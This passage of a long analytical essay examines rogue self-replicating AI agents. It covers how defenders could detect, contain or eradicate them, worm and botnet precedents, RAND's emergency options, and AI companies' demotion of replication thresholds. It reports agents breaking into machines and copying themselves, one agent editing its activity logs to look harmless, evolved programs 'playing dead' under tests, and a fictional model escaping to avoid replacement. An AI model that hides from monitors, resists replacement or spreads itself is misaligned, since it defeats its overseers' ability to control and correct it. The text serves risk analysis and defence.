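A cloud company can switch off a rented server in seconds without a court order, but it first has to know that the customer is a rogue agent. A server running a language model looks much like the servers around it. Identity checks avoid this problem by keeping agents from renting chips. Banks have to identify their customers almost everywhere, but most countries don't require cloud companies to do so. The US Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024 for foreign customers of American clouds, but had not adopted it when the administration changed a year later. Even an imperfect check would slow the growth of a population of agents, because they would face it again with every new account. It would do much less if other hosts with good chips didn't check identities.

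Payments are easier to trace than to stop. In 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid extortionists 75 bitcoin, and the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of them within about a month. But two months after thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, its chief executive reported that although investigators could still trace about 69 percent of the money, they had frozen less than 4 percent. Tracing might be enough to stop a rogue agent that rents its chips. The agent has to keep paying its host, so investigators can follow the payments to the company that owns the server, and that company can shut the server down if it is willing to cooperate.

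Copying a model also creates network traffic. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, and a new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Air and colleagues list other signs that defenders could look for, such as network scanning, unusual chip activity and a model-serving program that nobody installed. Any of these would look strange in an accountant's office. But the networks with the most suitable chips often belong to companies that work with AI, where this traffic is least suspicious because people move large models around all day.

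Patching a security flaw keeps new copies of an agent out but does not remove one already inside. To remove it, defenders have to disconnect the infected machine and cancel any login details the agent has stolen. They can also divide a network into segments so that an intruder on one machine can't reach all the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that these measures still work against a worm that adapts to its targets.

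Police have shut down entire botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, by seizing the servers that controlled them. In August 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, to its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download a removal program. A similar operation in January 2021 stopped another botnet, Emotet, for about ten months before criminals rebuilt it. Both operations worked because central servers controlled the infected machines. If copies of a rogue agent act independently, defenders have no such server to seize and must deal with each machine separately.

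An agent that relies on a company's model is the easiest to stop, because it can do nothing more once the company closes its account. But the company has to notice the agent first. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious on its side until six days after the main Hugging Face compromise ended. Anthropic's July search failed to find its January 2026 incident because the automated search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Both companies were searching records of their own tests, and one customer's agent among millions would presumably be harder to find. Closing accounts also has no effect on an agent that runs an open-weight model on hacked machines.

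### What happened to ordinary worms and botnets

Ordinary malware has been copying itself from computer to computer for decades, so it gives some idea of how well defenders do in practice.

| Malware | First seen | Peak size | How defenders got on | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | November 2008 | Estimates range from 5 to 15 million computers | Cut off most of its owners' control within months | Nearly a million infected computers in 2015 |
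| Mirai | August 2016 | About 600,000 devices | Numbers fell over the months after the peak; its creators pleaded guilty in December 2017 | The published code, which other people still build on |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of computers | A researcher triggered its off switch within hours | Altered versions without the switch, still circulating in 2019 |

The Conficker worm spread mainly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before the worm appeared. Infected computers checked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed daily, and researchers worked out how to predict the list. In early 2009, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses began registering or blocking those addresses before the worm's owners could use them.

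This took the botnet away from its owners but left the computers infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that national campaigns to help people disinfect their computers had made no visible difference. The infection was disappearing more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP. The number of infected computers fell from its peak to one million over six years, or roughly a tenth of a percent a day, compared with the 7 percent a day implied by Mandiant's figure.

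Conficker persisted partly because it did little noticeable harm once its owners had lost control, so few people had reason to look for it. A language model would be harder to overlook on a computer that somebody uses, since it would take up most of the memory and keep the graphics chip busy.

The Mirai malware infected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. Restarting a device removed it, but it often returned within minutes if the owner hadn't changed the password. In October 2016 attackers used a Mirai botnet to overwhelm Dyn, a company that directed traffic for many large websites, and made much of the American web unreachable for hours. Mirai's creators had already published its code, so arresting them couldn't stop others from using it. By the start of 2026 Kimwolf, a botnet related to Mirai, had infected about two million devices. Many were cheap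 Android TV boxes, the kind of hardware on which Zhou and Freeman ran a language model.

WannaCry shows how much luck can matter in stopping a worm. The worm checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did, so the researcher Marcus Hutchins halted most of its spread by registering the address. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw the worm used had been available for months. A month after WannaCry, NotPetya used the same flaw and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

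Defenders did best when they found something all the copies shared, such as a list of addresses or an off switch, and much worse when millions of people each had to fix their own machine.

### What changes when malware adapts

An adaptive worm can switch to another flaw after defenders patch one, so they would have to patch many flaws quickly. Guan and colleagues expect that a worm able to turn public warnings into working attacks within days would outpace many organisations' patching.

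Working out each attack is slow, however. The Toronto team's worm made hundreds of queries to its model for each target and needed about five days to reach half of the 33-machine network, whereas Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. Defenders would have had no chance of responding to Mirai by hand, but they might have days to respond to an adaptive worm. Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink, though, as models and chips get faster.

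Their worm also left the same traces wherever it went, including connections on unusual ports, newly added login keys and one stolen password used on several machines. The researchers warn that a future attacker might build a worm that hides. Every machine in their network could reach every other, which they call a worst case. In a network divided into segments, the worm would have had fewer targets from each machine it took over.

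An adaptive worm's copies still share some things, above all their need for a model. As Guan and colleagues emphasise, the worm has no single point of failure, but if defenders isolated the five machines with suitable chips, the copies on the other 28 would have no model to query. Finding five machines with expensive chips is much less work than cleaning all 33.

A population of agents may also learn from its failures. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests by Zhou and Freeman in which small models left notes for later copies. Success at setting up a new copy rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. The notes could also help defenders, because a captured copy would contain its instructions. Researchers could run that copy in a laboratory to see how it reacts to different defences.

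### Three kinds of population

A population's weak points depend mostly on where it runs. The growth rates below are illustrative, and the first two come from the earlier examples. The third assumes that a population on home devices doubles every three days, because Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

| | Rented data-centre chips | Hijacked servers | Home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
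| Most useful controls | Customer checks, payment tracing, closing accounts | Monitoring, patching, dividing networks, isolating machines | Updates from manufacturers, blocking by internet providers |
| Who can switch a copy off | The cloud company | The server's owner | Usually only the household |
| Growth per day before removals | 3.6% | 3% | 23% |
| Removals needed to shrink it | More than 3.6% a day | More than 3% a day | More than 23% a day |
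| Speed and ability | Fast; can run large models | Fast, but usually limited to models that fit on one or a few chips | Very slow; small models only |

#### Rented chips

Agents that rent chips remain the most capable but are the most exposed to detection. Each copy has a hosting provider, a bill and a payment record, and finding one copy can lead to others that share an account or a source of money. Because the number of these agents grows slowly, defenders could shrink the population in the example by removing one copy in 25 each day. That seems achievable at large cloud companies if they look for the agents, but much less so at small hosts that don't check their customers.

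#### Hijacked servers

Several security experts doubt that agents would do nearly as well on real servers as they did in the 2026 tests. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look far less scary in a company with even "a medium level of monitoring". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself. He thinks criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks are the more realistic concern for now.

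Air and colleagues accept much of this. Their targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and have flaws that current open-weight models can exploit. They expect finding such servers to get easier as capable models shrink and more servers have suitable chips.

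These objections are strongest for well-run networks. A rogue population can survive on badly run ones, and the break-ins of 2026 show that agents can get into real organisations. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min) also warns that shutting down one infected computer isn't enough once the agent has made working copies elsewhere. Still, a server with a data-centre chip costs a lot to run, and its owner has a reason to find out why it's busy. A removal rate of a few percent a day is therefore more plausible for such servers than Conficker's record suggests.

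#### Home devices

A population on home devices would be the hardest to remove. According to Nolan, developers can monitor and shut down the largest models because these have to run in data centres, but a small model spread over millions of insecure devices would have no central off switch. Few people check their television boxes for intrusions, and many off-brand manufacturers never issue updates. If defenders cleaned only 0.1% of infected devices a day, as happened with Conficker, they would barely slow a population that doubled every three days, and it would keep growing until it ran out of vulnerable devices.

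Such a population would also be very slow. A million hijacked television boxes would produce about 94 million tokens an hour at the speed Zhou and Freeman got from their 15 boxes. That much text costs between $11 and $33 at the prices Ornn calculated for open-weight models on fully used chips. The million boxes would therefore produce roughly as much text as one busy server with eight H100s, and each copy would take days to do a task that the server finishes in minutes.

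The copies would also be fragile. If a copy needs 15 boxes and has no spares, and each box is online 95 percent of the time, all 15 are online together less than half the time. Smaller models on single devices would avoid this problem, but they make more mistakes. Home devices are therefore a poor base for a rogue population that earns money, does research or keeps up with improving defences. They could still do serious harm, since Mirai's devices ran no AI and overwhelmed Dyn with traffic.

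### Emergency measures against a global rogue AI

If all these controls failed and a rogue AI threatened the survival of governments or humanity, a state might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

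The most destructive way to shut down rogue agents would be to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Computers in a data centre might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength. The pulses could also cripple electricity grids that people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

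Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to do. Vermeer considers several ways:

- *Withdrawing routes.* The largest network operators could stop announcing how to reach the addresses they serve. The United States would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and many are based abroad.
- *Disabling the domain name system*, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, so this might be more practical. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI might not need the names.
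- *Disconnecting cables and exchange points.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Cutting the busiest would disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

Any of these would also disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. A shutdown could stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating, but people would still have to find and remove the copies already running, without the internet to organise the work.

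Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI against the rogue one. He describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, while "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue copies and delete them. The hunters could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power, and Vermeer thinks this advantage might be decisive. But a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape control, and restrictions that prevented this might make it too weak.

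Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, though AI tools look more promising than the other two. He recommends that governments plan a joint response in advance, but he most emphasizes preventing a crisis.

This conclusion applies to an extreme case, in which an AI can survive without human maintainers and has spread, or will soon spread, around the world. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, which would be a large part of the defence against a few thousand copies on rented or hacked servers. His study is therefore weak evidence that defenders would lose to a small rogue population. It gives more support to the claim that governments have no good last resort if they let a very capable population become large.

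Governments would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played members of the US National Security Council responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, and one of their key needs was to establish who was responsible. A government that mistook the agents for a foreign state's hackers might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to switch off servers.

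### Suppression and eradication

Suppressing a rogue population means keeping it small, while eradicating it means that no copies are running and none will start again. Defenders suppressed the Conficker worm within months, in the sense that its owners could no longer do much with it, but had not eradicated it six years later.

Agents that run open-weight models are close to impossible to eradicate. A developer can take down the download page but can't delete the files on other people's disks. A file on an unplugged disk uses no chips, sends no traffic and incurs no rental charges, so none of the controls described here would detect it. Even if defenders shut down every running copy, anyone with the file could start another. Defenders have some chance of recovering every copy of stolen weights while a single thief holds them, but almost none after someone posts them online.

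Suppression then becomes permanent work. If copies start successors at a rate b and defenders remove them at a higher rate d, while people release s new agents a day, the population settles at

s/(d − b)

Suppose people release two agents a day and the daily removal rate exceeds the copying rate by 4 percentage points. The population levels off at about 50 copies. If defenders relax and the difference falls to 1 point, the population rises to about 200. Without new releases it would die out in both cases, but it persists as long as people keep releasing agents. A government that later wanted to halt AI altogether would also have to deal with those copies.

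The formula has no stable answer once b exceeds d. A better open-weight model could raise b above d in a single day, because people could run it as soon as they downloaded it, while defenders might need months to raise d. The defenders' head start with the best closed models would give them a chance to raise d in advance.

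## Catastrophe in itself or early warning sign

A rogue population that defenders could contain but not eliminate would, at its smallest, be a crime problem. Renting chips for the 300 eight-chip copies in the earlier example would cost about $62 million a year, and the agents would probably get much of that money through fraud. This is far below the damage that AI companies count as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. To do $200 billion of damage through fraud alone, rogue agents would have to steal 12 times the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2024.

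Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain what the agents would do besides survive. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon tried to do this in a 2024 essay written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, relying mostly on natural selection among the copies. Other researchers worry more about cyberattacks, biological weapons or self-improvement, each of which requires an ability that copying doesn't supply.

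### What the agents would need besides survival

#### Cyberattacks

The NotPetya worm did more than $10 billion of damage in 2017 without AI. To do 20 times as much, rogue agents would have to disable many well-defended essential systems, such as power grids and payment networks, faster than their operators could restore them. This would take roughly the hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "Critical". A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

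The open-weight models in the 2026 replication tests attacked machines with common, planted flaws, which is much easier. The best closed models may be close to the threshold, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might meet it. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, one could reach Astra's August level between December 2026 and March 2027.

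Rogue agents would also need a reason to attack. In the discussion under Segerie and Gédéon's essay, one commenter compares the worst case to a major solar flare, with banks failing and almost every connected device possibly compromised. But agents that earn their rent online would be destroying their own income. Such a catastrophe therefore seems to require either a bad accident or an agent that someone has told to do damage. Someone who wanted that could do much of the same damage with agents they control, though an attack by rogue agents would be harder to call off.

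#### Biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. Even then, someone has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

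Rogue agents would have to hire or deceive people to do that work while hiding from the police. Having more copies wouldn't help much, because every copy of a model that can't explain how to grow a pathogen has the same limitation. The short story *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* shows how much else has to go right. An AI called U3 designs pathogens in simulations and has them tested by scientists it has deceived into thinking they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's. Before releasing the pathogens in 30 cities, it vaccinates criminal groups and cults so that they can rebuild industry for it. U3 also has copies working inside the company that built it, so its escape is only a small part of the plan.

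Rogue agents add little to the more ordinary danger that a would-be terrorist gets help from AI. No company can close the account of a terrorist who uses a rogue agent, but the same is true if the terrorist runs an open-weight model directly.

#### Self-improvement

Agents that were good at AI research could spend their income on building better models and eventually gain whatever abilities they lacked. The main objection is again that they would fall behind companies with far more computing power.

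Two commenters on the 2024 essay disagree about how decisive this objection is. One thinks that once agents can survive, a moderate ability to improve themselves is enough to make the situation "reasonably scary". The other replies that the agents would have to be extremely good at either replication or research to keep up, unless the companies slowed down a lot. The first commenter is worried about that case, and guesses that powerful AI in the wild would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work. Governments can find the human employees of ordinary AI projects, but rogue projects might not have any. If the guess is right, rogue agents could do harm by undermining a slowdown, even without outcompeting anyone.

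Hardware would limit research more than it would limit running one very good model. Another commenter made a rough estimate for a model with 10 terabytes of weights, split across 20 servers with eight H100s each. Each server would pass about 32 kilobytes per token to the next, so an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second could carry around 30,000 tokens a second. Half that speed would still be useful, though the commenter considered the set-up borderline. At November's price, the 20 servers would cost about $4.1 million a year, which a successful extortion gang could afford. Training a competitive successor would take thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

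In another story, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, the AI overcomes this shortage by hijacking a billion devices. A billion devices as slow as the television boxes Zhou and Freeman tested would produce about as much text as 1,000 busy eight-chip servers. They would be much worse than those servers at training, because they would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

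### Natural selection among the copies

The selection argument applies even if the first rogue agents are neither very capable nor malicious. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set out a general version of it in 2023. Natural selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many successors they leave. If rogue agents met those conditions, those best at spreading and avoiding removal would become more common, whatever their creators had wanted.

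It is not obvious that rogue agents meet the first condition. Living things mutate because biological copying is inexact, but a computer copies a file of weights exactly. Variation among rogue agents would have to come from another source, such as a copy that rewrites its instructions, retrains itself slightly or switches to another model. An agent that switches models loses any changes it made to its old weights and passes on only its scaffolding and text, meaning its instructions and notes. The copies in Zhou and Freeman's tests already improved by passing on notes.

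Instructions include goals, so selection could change what the agents pursue. Suppose nearly all the agents in a population spend half their surplus on a task their creator gave them, and grow by 1.8 percent a day. One in 1,000 has lost that instruction and spends everything on new copies, so its line grows by 3.6 percent a day. The ratio between the two groups changes by a factor of

e^(0.018t)

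after t days. The second group catches up when this factor reaches 999, which takes about 384 days. From then on, most of the agents exist only to make more agents.

A year is slow compared with deliberate design. In that time, companies would release several better open-weight models and defenders would change their methods. In the 2024 discussion, one of the essay's authors accepted that evolution alone is slow but expected much of the improvement to come from open-source programmers, who would keep making models smaller and easier to run for their own reasons.

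Selection can also defeat the tests people use to control it. The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with simple programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and not copy themselves there. Segerie and Gédéon cite this "playing dead" as something rogue agents might do. Defenders who removed only the copies they noticed would similarly select for copies that are hard to notice.

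But an agent can be hard to notice without being dangerous. Rogue agents might last longest by doing little harm, as Conficker did, or by working so well that their customers would object to losing them. Selection favours agents that spread, and an agent that attacked a power grid would give governments a strong reason to hunt down related agents. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect agents that are hard to remove, but weaker reason to expect agents that try to take over.

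### Segerie and Gédéon's case for catastrophe

Segerie and Gédéon start with an agent that can reliably earn the price of the chip it runs on. They argue that its copies would multiply exponentially and then level off, perhaps at a modest number, leaving society with something like an endemic virus. People can't delete the open weights, and they can't switch off the internet for long without starving cities. An agent could also lie dormant on someone's computer. Once nobody can get rid of the agents, selection can act on them indefinitely, and Segerie and Gédéon expect it to eventually push them toward a full takeover.

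They estimate a 60 percent chance that this process becomes irreversible and leads to a gradual loss of control. The estimate applies only if agents reach what they call full adaptation, which includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. One of their examples is an agent that retrains itself slightly to avoid detection. Security software can recognise a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and changing even one weight changes the hash completely.

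The 60 percent is the chance of losing control if fully adaptive agents appear, not the chance that they kill everyone. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of such agents would get 6 percent for this route to loss of control. Segerie and Gédéon expect the early versions to be "very dumb" and possible to stop, and they don't expect to die because of the first agents capable of ARA. They are much more afraid of the next generation. About two and a half years ago, they thought agents like these might be six months to five years away.

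No agent has publicly shown full adaptation. In the 2026 replication tests, nobody was trying to remove the copies. In AISI's test, the agent that edited its earlier activity to look harmless showed some of the necessary skill, but it was running on machines AISI could switch off.

The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from agents being permanent to their becoming powerful. It doesn't model how fast selection would work or what would limit it, and it presents its probability as a feeling. A critic in the discussion argued that a permanent nuisance that kills some people would be small next to the benefits of AI, and wouldn't support phrases such as "point of no return". One author conceded that some of the wording was "a bit too much", but still thought that a loss of control might be irreversible because the agents would be so hard to stop.

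The two make a stronger case when they doubt that people would respond in time. Another commenter put the chance of a very cautious response, in which people hunt down every autonomous AI, at only about 60 percent. In 2024 this commenter knew of no law anywhere that banned an autonomous AI merely for existing. Removing the agents everywhere would also require dozens of countries to cooperate. If the agents behaved like harmless small businesses, many people would see no reason to act until an agent did something terrible.

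### The "AI 2027" scenario and what happened

*AI 2027* is a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a leading company called OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that its model Agent-2 could probably survive and replicate if it escaped. OpenBrain keeps the model private, and the later disaster comes from Agent-2's successors inside the company.

Another forecaster wrote a version in which rogue agents appear earlier. Uncontrolled replication starts in mid-2026, and about 100,000 instances are running by November. They are too limited to be a major concern, so the story otherwise continues much as in the original until October 2027, when Agent-4, a far more capable model, discovers that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer one, and escapes. Even in this version, the catastrophe begins with a model that a company built and used for its own research,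 rather than with the 100,000 weak agents.

The scenario was roughly right about when agents would be able to copy themselves. In May 2026, Palisade's agents broke into machines and copied themselves across four countries, and by the summer models were getting into real companies' systems. But as of early December, nobody had confirmed even a small self-sustaining population of agents.

A population of agents would have had to double every 7.4 days to grow from one copy on 1 July to 100,000 on 1 November. If people had released 1,000 agents at the start, it would have had to double every 18.5 days, close to the 19 days in the earlier example of a population with a 25 percent profit margin and no removals. That is conceivable, but it requires a thousand working agents on the first day and defenders who do nothing for four months.

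The agents would also have left a financial trail. At November's price, running 100,000 copies on one H100 each would cost $2.6 billion a year, about 16 percent of the losses reported to the FBI. If each eight-chip server ran 50 copies at once, the cost would fall to about $410 million a year. A few dozen forgotten agents could easily escape notice, but a population this large would be much less likely to.

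### Replication as a measure of other dangers

A commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's essay argues that most of this worry comes from a misunderstanding. The commenter says researchers introduced ARA mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and people later mistook it for a threat in itself. The commenter also reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, regrets how far this has gone. That report is second-hand, and the commenter's account leaves out part of the history. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at the centre, did present ARA as a practical thing to test, but they also argued that replication would itself make harm harder to bound.

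The same commenter thinks the greater danger comes from models that people deploy on purpose. While rogue agents struggled to keep running, millions of other models, some possibly misaligned, would be doing sensitive work, including building the next generation of AI. Those models would already have the computing power and access to important systems that a rogue agent would have to get while people tried to shut it down.

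One of Anthropic's main risk thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge safety. It might later apply to governments.

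Another commenter objects that a larger danger doesn't make a smaller one safe. That's fair, but it doesn't show that the smaller danger is serious. The two dangers can also combine. A misaligned model inside a company could help a copy escape, and agents outside could steal the company's newer models.

#### Ruling out danger by ruling out ARA

An intermediate view is that ARA makes a reasonable upper bound. An agent that can't rent a server, install its own weights and recover from setbacks probably can't run a long criminal campaign or train a successor by itself. If developers can show that a model fails at these easier tasks, they can rule out a group of dangers without testing for each one.

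As with Wijk's threshold, passing is weaker evidence than failing, because surviving takes much less skill than the things people fear most. One commenter first said that most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing, then accepted another's estimate that ARA takes the skill of a decent but not amazing software engineer. A commenter who expects human-level rogue agents to be hard to shut down explicitly does not claim that their survival skills would let them take over or do significant damage.

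The bound also covers only agents that act independently. A model that would be caught within an hour on the open internet might still do serious harm with the access its own company has given it, as several people in the discussion agreed.

Once models pass the replication test, developers can no longer use it to bound the risk. In 2023 they could say with some confidence that their models couldn't replicate. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in most of its attempts to break into an easy target and install a working model. Developers of the leading models now have to argue that the models couldn't evade defenders or earn enough money to keep running, which is harder to test, or that they wouldn't try.

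### Which abilities come first

Replication works as an early warning only if it appears before the dangers it warns of. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether it does, but the evidence allows a rough answer, which depends on what counts as replication.

In the easiest tests, where the agent already had access to the target machine, even small open-weight models could copy themselves by 2025. This ability appeared too early to give much information about danger. In Palisade's tests, models later completed the full sequence of breaking into a machine, installing a model and starting it, which can be compared with other abilities.

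Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Neither company had proof that its model could help someone build such a weapon, but both had good enough reason to act. In Palisade's self-replication test, Opus 4 rarely produced a working copy of itself and GPT-5 never did. The safeguards were therefore needed before either model could replicate reliably, and a warning based on replication would have come too late.

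*Hacking.* Air and colleagues found that all the models they tested broke into the target at high rates, while their success at copying varied much more. Part of this gap is built into the test, because an agent had to break in before it could copy anything, but its size is still informative. GPT-5.1 produced no copies in the 85 runs in which it didn't refuse, so its true success rate was probably below 4 percent. Replication was a late signal of hacking ability too. Models got into real organisations from January 2026, and Astra may have reached OpenAI's highest hacking threshold in August, but no agent has yet been shown to support itself.

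*AI research.* Full automation, by contrast, would probably come after replication. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research had probably doubled the pace of progress. Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware is a small part of what those engineers do, so a model that could replace them could almost certainly install itself. This inference from the skills involved is untested, but it suggests that replication could give some warning of runaway self-improvement, the danger the companies most want to be warned about.

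The hardest form of replication might come last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, has three tiers for loss of control. It lists gaining resources and expanding "against active countermeasures" as an example of the highest tier, where models also outperform the world's leading experts on most complex projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. But if their order is roughly right, nearly every other danger will have arrived before a lasting rogue population does, which would be too late for anyone waiting for such a population before taking precautions against those dangers.

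### How AI companies changed their thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities require stronger safeguards. Three leading developers initially treated replication as one of those abilities, but all three demoted it within seven months.

| Company | Original treatment | Demotion | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: early signs of ARA trigger stricter safeguards | October 2024: a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing | July 2026: no replication threshold |
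| OpenAI | December 2023: part of "model autonomy", a tracked risk | April 2025: a category for further research | August 2026: plans to revise the framework |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a threshold called "Autonomy level 1" | February 2025: removed | April 2026: a lower-level threshold for stealth and situational awareness |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic explained in its change log that it had originally used ARA because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024, it believed that the abilities at the level it had first considered didn't require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Air and colleagues note that version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds.

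Critics thought this explained too little. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post, objects that the company turned a firm trigger into a checkpoint without giving its reasoning. The change log gives a reason but doesn't explain why the weaker safeguards would be enough for a model that could replicate. A second post, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, points out that the old policy aimed at "containment", which was supposed to cover both theft and models copying themselves out, while the 2024 version covered only security.

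It was also unclear how the original threshold related to a warning line that Anthropic used in practice. A model crossed this line if it passed at least half of five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concludes that Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its policy but may have chosen a poor warning test.

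#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's first framework, the company could not release a model that still scored above "medium" in a tracked category after safeguards, or further develop one that scored above "high". Version 2, in April 2025, split model autonomy into separate parts. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, while ARA became a "research category", which the company studies but which doesn't delay a release.

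OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, people must not already be able to cause it without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said its account of how replication would lead to severe harm wasn't yet mature enough for it to track replication.

OpenAI's definition of ARA makes those criteria hard to meet. It counts only severe harm that agents cause without using any ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, so harm from serious hacking, biological weapons or self-improvement goes into another category. What remains is mostly fraud and similar crime, which would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it relies on the separate categories to catch a danger that comes from combining moderate skills with a very large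 number of copies, the case that worried Kinniment and colleagues.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the approach of defending only against threats one can describe in detail, especially for replication. The objection has some merit, because a capable agent might find a route to harm that nobody had described. But a company can't delay releases over every danger it can't describe, so it needs some way to choose which dangers justify a delay.

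#### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set the clearest of the three original thresholds. A model reached this threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Much like Kinniment and colleagues, Google reasoned that such a model could do harm in many ways and that a shortage of resources wouldn't hold it back.

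Google dropped the threshold nine months later, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It explained in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. Google thought the risk of people misusing such a model required no extra restrictions on its release, and that the second of RAND's five security levels would be adequate. It recommended the fourth level for a model that could fully automate AI research.

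Google has since shifted its focus further toward the danger from models inside companies. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes extending safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for whether a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google no longer measures replication separately, but its security measures are also meant to stop a model from copying itself out of Google's systems.

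#### What the demotions are worth as evidence

The three companies reached similar decisions for different reasons. Anthropic and Google concluded that replication at the level they had been testing needed no special safeguards, or that other rules covered it. OpenAI concluded that it didn't yet understand the threat well enough. None of these documents contains a detailed analysis of what a rogue population would do, and companies have a commercial interest in fewer thresholds that can delay a release. But they kept or added thresholds for AI research, which could delay releases just as much, so that interest probably doesn't fully explain their decisions.

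The frameworks also govern only what each company does with its own models, so a threshold at Anthropic doesn't affect someone who downloads Qwen and tells it to spread. The demotions are therefore better evidence about the risk from closed models that their developers still control than about the risk from open-weight agents, which are the most likely source of a rogue population.

All three demotions came before the 2026 tests, when models were much worse at copying themselves to machines they had to break into. Better results wouldn't necessarily change Google's reasoning, since its misalignment rules would still apply. They could weaken OpenAI's explanation more, because researchers now have working tests of replication and a clearer idea of how it might happen. OpenAI's framework already lists making ARA a tracked category again as a possible response.

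## What a training-compute cap would and would not prevent

A training-compute cap reduces the danger from rogue agents only if it stops developers from training the models those agents would run. Whether it does depends on how high the cap is set, and the highest proposed cap is 1,000 times the lowest.

### The proposed ceilings

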